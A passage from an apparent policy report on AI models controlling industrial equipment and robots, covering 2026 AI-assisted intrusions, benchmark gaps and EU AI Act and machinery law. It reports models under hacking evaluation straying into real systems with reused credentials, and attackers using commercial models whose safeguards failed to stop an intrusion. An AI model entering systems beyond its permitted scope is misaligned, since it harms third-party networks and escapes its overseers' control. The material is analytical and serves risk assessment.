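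Dragos concluded that the models had contributed no new industrial attack methods, but had given the attackers knowledge they lacked and cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours. It also wrote that it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that some public discussion had amplified fear and hype. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so its caution runs against its commercial interest and deserves some weight. But its assessment was public by early May 2026, months before either Astra model was available as a product, and the attackers had used models available by February.

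### Other incidents in 2026

Models have also entered real systems with no criminal directing them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI strayed into real systems in summer 2026 while evaluators were testing their hacking skills. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. The best known of OpenAI's cases, the break-in at Hugging Face, had no known physical effect, but that doesn't establish whether any other agent incident affected physical equipment. An agent that strays into an unfamiliar network may have no information about what the network controls, and its developer may have none either.

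On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks across several sectors, though not specifically on plants (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability they could not already obtain.

Three weeks earlier, officials had said that a surge in newly discovered software flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI more before the total number of attacks rises to match the number of flaws. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and attackers have already tried such an attack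 in Monterrey.

### Comparing the tests with the incidents

In both Booz Allen's laboratory and Monterrey, models quickly worked out an unfamiliar environment and found the route towards the industrial equipment. Models also completed industrial attacks in the tests, but the Monterrey attackers failed to cross into OT.

Timing probably explains part of the gap, since the strongest test results come from newer models. Motive may also matter, because the attackers in Monterrey had come for data and OT was an afterthought. If timing is the main reason, incidents should start to resemble the tests as attackers get better models. If instead interlocks, staff and the difficulty of the engineering stop attackers, better models will lead to more intrusions but not many more physical effects. There is not yet enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

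Disabled safeguards explain less of the gap than one might expect. The attackers in Monterrey used commercial versions of Claude and GPT, whose safeguards evidently did not prevent the intrusion. Other attackers use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and the lag had shrunk by early 2026. AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's more recent jump.

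The incident record is also incomplete, because a utility may keep an intrusion quiet or never notice it. Even when investigators find an intrusion, they often cannot tell whether the attacker used a model. In Monterrey they could tell only because they had the attackers' files. Large physical effects are harder to hide because customers notice when the water stops, although engineers might mistake an attack for a faulty pump. Dragos's investigations found no such disruption, which is therefore fairly good evidence against major outages up to spring 2026, but much weaker evidence against failed attempts and small disturbances.

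Neither source accounts for repeated attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at any one utility, an attacker who tries 200 utilities has about an 87% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 200 attempts would cost about $34,000. Real networks will differ in difficulty and cost, but a low success rate in a test is weak evidence of safety when attempts are this cheap.

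### Operators who connect models themselves

An operator who connects a model to plant controls immediately gives it the access that an attacker has to work to gain. Interlocks and staff are then the main protection against a mistake.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025, together with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The document advises owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers AI in general, including predictive software much narrower than a general-purpose model.

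CISA and its partners single out two risks at the start. One is drift, in which a model of the process gradually stops matching the plant, for example because pumps wear out or a new factory changes the demand for water. The other is that AI leads a person or system to bypass a safety process. For instance, an operator might skip a manual check because the software has always been right.

Drift is hard to notice because the system doesn't break at any one moment. It is less likely than a bad update to cause a systemic failure, since each plant changes differently. A bypassed safeguard is more serious at a single site, because it removes the protection that would contain a mistake.

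CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) lists the agencies' four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI and educate their staff, assess whether a particular use in OT is justified, set up governance and continuous testing, and build in oversight and safety measures. Much of this depends on people who can still run the plant without the software, and that skill fades if they rarely practise it.

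Cyber ranges offer little help with the testing, because they measure whether a model can cause harm in a deliberate attack. An operator needs to know how often a model causes harm by mistake during normal operation, and that requires long trials. A model that adjusts a pumping station every five minutes issues about 105,000 commands a year. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the station receives about ten dangerous commands a year, but a trial of 1,000 commands would have a 90% chance of finding none. The interlocks would determine how many of those ten caused damage.

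## Studies of coverage: who assesses physical control and which law applies

The Code of Practice largely lets each signatory decide whether to assess physical control, so it is important to know whether providers assess it and which other laws apply if they don't.

### Public benchmarks

Developers often report their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, counted how many of these questions bear on each capability and propensity in the Code. They took five benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set written by experts. They left out tests of coding and mathematics as less relevant to safety.

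Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted all 194,955 questions and could give each one several labels. The researchers chose it from three models because its labels came closest to those human experts had given 597 of the questions. Its Cohen's kappa for capabilities was 0.75, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Assigned to physical control |
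|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 245 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 23 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 115,700 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 2,500 | 3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 10,962 | 1 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 0 |

The total is 277, or about one question in 700, and even that is probably too high because it includes questions from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes in ambiguous situations involving people. A model could answer every BBQ question correctly without being able to operate a robot. Excluding BBQ leaves only 32 questions.

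Prandi and colleagues don't explain the BBQ result. Their model also assigned exactly 245 BBQ questions to "lawlessness", so it may have given both labels to the same batch, though this could be a coincidence. At the rate the model found, the 597 questions used in the check against human experts would contain on average fewer than one about physical control, so the kappa score barely measures agreement on this category.

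The count also poorly reflects what companies test. The model identified only 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities and 17 on CBRN, yet developers test for both with separate specialised evaluations. The six benchmarks consist of written questions, so they could not include a robot test. Such tests now exist, including the humanoid trials by Artificial Analysis, so a provider can no longer say that nobody knows how to measure the capability.

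The study also maps capabilities to the four specified risks. The Code contains no such map, so the researchers made one by considering how each harm might come about. They linked eleven of the thirteen capabilities on their list to at least one specified risk, leaving out only long-horizon planning and physical control. They also left out unreliable performance, the propensity that matters most for accidents.

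This map is a matter of judgement, and other experts might well link physical control to cyber offence, since an attack on a power station can cause physical damage. But it illustrates how a provider that works back from the four risks to the capabilities behind them may never consider physical control.

### What providers test and report

Some large providers test their models on machines, as Anthropic did with robot dogs and Google DeepMind did with its ASIMOV benchmarks. These experiments measure what a model can do or what it refuses to do. In a systemic-risk assessment, the provider also has to estimate how likely and severe the resulting harm would be, and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

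Outside work on compliance with the Code barely covers physical control. The Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers draw out their models' full abilities during testing, as Appendix 3.2 requires. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it describes tests involving cyberattacks, CBRN, alignment and AI research, but none involving robots or industrial equipment. For the other five developers, it found no mention of methods for drawing out full abilities. This is weak evidence about physical control, because the comparison covers 2025 models such as GPT-5 and is about testing methods rather than the risks each company assesses.

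METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. Its list of capabilities to consider includes autonomy, self-replication and tool use but omits physical control. Its list of affordances omits access to physical systems, so a developer that copied both lists would miss the two items that most directly concern machines. The template does mention infrastructure elsewhere, as an example of a risk to review and as a setting where developers should work with customers to prevent sabotage by the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code.

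Neither document shows whether any particular signatory has assessed physical control as a systemic risk. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only where necessary, so a company may have assessed this risk without saying so publicly. The AI Office could find out by reading the full reports.

### The dispute over the list of four

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital-rights organisation CDT argues that the Code's drafters read the AI Act too narrowly. According to CDT, they counted a risk as a main risk only if it came from the abilities that set the most advanced models apart. CDT objects that the Act also ties systemic risk to a model's reach. On that view, an ordinary failing can become systemic when a very widely used model repeats it. The paper applies this argument to discrimination and privacy and doesn't discuss robots.

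Part of this reasoning also applies to physical control. Recital 110 lists it alongside discrimination and privacy, and a modest fault in a model that runs thousands of machines matters because of the model's reach. But the narrow reading is less of an obstacle here than it is for discrimination. The newest models are much better than earlier ones at steering unfamiliar machines, so the drafters could have put physical control on the main list even under their own narrow reading.

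CDT also noticed that the third draft required external assessors to examine only the risks that the provider had identified. Under that rule, an assessor would have no duty to point out that the provider had left physical control off its list of risks.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued in the opposite direction. It urged the drafters to confine the Code to what a company can do "at the model layer" and to delete a duty to evaluate a model for every relevant deployment, present or future. Under this proposal, the Act's rules on high-risk systems would cover finished products, and model providers would investigate problems that their customers reported.

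The submission doesn't mention robots, but its argument applies well to them. A model provider can't inspect every forklift and pump, and in Anthropic's tests a better interface made the same model about five times as successful with a robot arm. The customer knows the machine but can't examine or retrain the model, and sees only its own sites. If an update causes the same fault at 500 sites, the provider is best placed to notice the pattern. The provider's inability to inspect every machine is a good reason to limit how much testing it must do for each one, but not to exclude machines from its assessment.

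Another defence of the list is that cyber offence and loss of control already cover the main routes to physical harm. The hypothetical burst water main is a local exception, but a larger one is possible. Suppose hospitals in several countries use delivery robots that run on the same general-purpose model, and an update makes the model misjudge distances on shiny floors. The robots knock patients over until staff switch them off. Neither category would cover this harm, because nobody attacked the robots and the model was still carrying out its assigned task.

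Cyber offence, CBRN and harmful manipulation plainly don't apply. Loss of control is a closer call. METR paraphrases it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Staff arguably can't reliably direct a robot that keeps hitting people, but they can still switch it off, and the provider can reverse the update. A definition broad enough to include this case would also cover almost any malfunction. The causes METR lists, such as deception and power-seeking, also suggest something more than a robot misjudging distance.

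The defence therefore works for attacks and for models that resist their operators, but not for ordinary accidents on a large scale. A provider can identify such accidents under the open part of Measure 2.1. If it doesn't, only other duties and other laws protect against them.

### Which robot models count as general-purpose

The Code and its underlying duties apply only to general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on which models count. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the main test is whether a model's training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and whether it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the model must competently perform a wide range of tasks. Whether a model qualifies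 can still depend on its "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define.

GPT-6 Astra clearly qualifies, because it is a general language model that can also steer robots. A robot planner that writes its steps in words probably qualifies too, if its training was large enough. A vision-language-action model that outputs only movements is a harder case. Its developer could argue that it falls outside the rules because movements are not on the Commission's list. The Commission could reply that the list is only a guide, and that opening drawers, folding clothes and sorting parts are distinct tasks under Article 3.

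Some robot models are too specialised to count as general-purpose under any interpretation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the guidelines exclude models trained only for a narrow task such as playing chess, even if they used ten times the threshold for training compute. The guidelines would presumably also exclude a model that can only weld car doors.

Few public figures exist for the computation used to train movement models, but a common approximation gives a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training data. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations, just below the Commission's threshold. The same model would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes high-impact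 capabilities.

A movement model small enough to run on a robot is therefore unlikely to reach the higher threshold. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Unless it does, the strictest duties may apply to a robot's planner but not to the model that moves its arms, which would be strange if the movements caused the accident.

### Rules for machines and infrastructure

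The AI Act also regulates finished AI systems that it classes as high-risk. One category covers regulated products that need an independent safety assessment, and AI that serves as a safety component in them. Another covers AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's definition of a safety component, its treatment of machinery and its dates.

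A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for automation, convenience or better performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A company therefore can't avoid the rules merely by calling the model that drives its forklifts automation.

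The boundary is less clear for infrastructure. In examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk. A robot that patrols a heating plant is not, because it can detect problems but not intervene. A system that forecasts electricity demand isn't high-risk either, because other equipment handles the core safety functions.

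An AI agent that runs a pumping station falls between these examples because it acts directly on the equipment, as the traffic system does, but separate interlocks may handle safety. The Commission's wider guidance is also unsettled. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems to 19 May 2026, two months before the new definition took effect.

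Most robots are also machines under EU product law. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive, covers hazards such as faulty emergency stops and people getting trapped. Perlo and colleagues point out that it also addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and forbids them to act outside their defined task and movement space. The regulation has exceptions for self-driving vehicles and aerial drones, which have their own rules. EU drone law, for example, requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every flight, even when the drone navigates by itself.

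Before the 2026 amendment, robot makers faced the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the Machinery Regulation. Legislators wanted to remove the overlap, so only a few provisions of the Act now apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) now describes the regulation as the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine.

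| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation in general | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk rules for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendment did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers. The model inside a robot may therefore be subject to AI rules for more than a year while the robot itself is subject only to general machinery law. The rules could be even more complicated for surgical robots, whose makers may have to send different AI functions through different approval procedures, according to Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*.

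Older infrastructure systems are exempt. A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling identical units without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't specify this.

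The new arrangement for machinery may also leave a gap between model providers and robot makers. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on what information and technical access the maker needs. Article 25 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. Robot makers would still receive the general documentation that Article 53 requires, but they may have to bargain for anything more. A small manufacturer might struggle to learn how a large company's model tends to fail.

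Supervision is also divided. The amendment gives the AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but not of regulated products or critical infrastructure. If one company made both the hospital robots and their model, the AI Office would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the robots, so a proper investigation of the accidents would require both the Office and the national authorities.

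### Is product-safety law enough?

The case for regulating robots through machinery law, which the 2026 amendment partly adopts, is convincing for a single machine but weaker for a fleet. Safety engineers have long experience with emergency stops, speed limits and fences, which protect people whatever made the model fail. A delivery robot that halts on contact does little damage whether the cause is a bad update or a hacker. But across a fleet, each manufacturer can pass its own safety assessment while relying on the same model as its competitors, and emergency stops don't help if the harm comes from all the robots stopping at once.

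Perlo and colleagues doubt that present law is adequate even for single machines. Cars mostly stay on roads, but a general-purpose robot may enter homes, shops and schools. Laboratories used to testing materials and locks are also poorly prepared to evaluate the robot's decisions. Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to require safety evaluations and certification before the public can use such robots. Among other tests, they suggest measuring how well behaviour learned in simulation carries over to the real world and how well the robot resists attempts to bypass its safeguards.

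They also criticise the rules on monitoring robots after sale, calling it contradictory that machinery law requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year while the AI Act requires at least six months. This seems overstated, since a company that keeps the data for a year satisfies both. Their broader complaint about overlapping laws was stronger, but it predates the 2026 amendment, which removed much of the overlap. Certification is also difficult for models that change after sale, because a certificate describes the version that the laboratory tested and is little evidence about later updates unless someone repeats the relevant tests.

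Liu is more concerned that governments can't see where companies are deploying these machines. The argument is mainly about jobs and market power, but one proposal would also help with accidents. Large operators would regularly report which model version each system runs, who supplied and installed it, where it works and for how many hours. Regulators could then see how many machines depend on one model, and whom to contact when it fails. Liu would scale the reporting requirements to the size and risk of the deployment, so that a small trial would face lighter requirements than a national rollout.

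Liu cautions that few such robots are in full commercial use, and this is the best support for the view that robotics is too immature to pose a systemic risk. A provider could reasonably conclude that no fleet is yet large enough to cause harm across the Union, though that conclusion could soon become outdated. The immaturity argument is much less persuasive for infrastructure. Pumps, valves and traffic lights are already installed and under computer control, so a model could reach many of them without needing robots.
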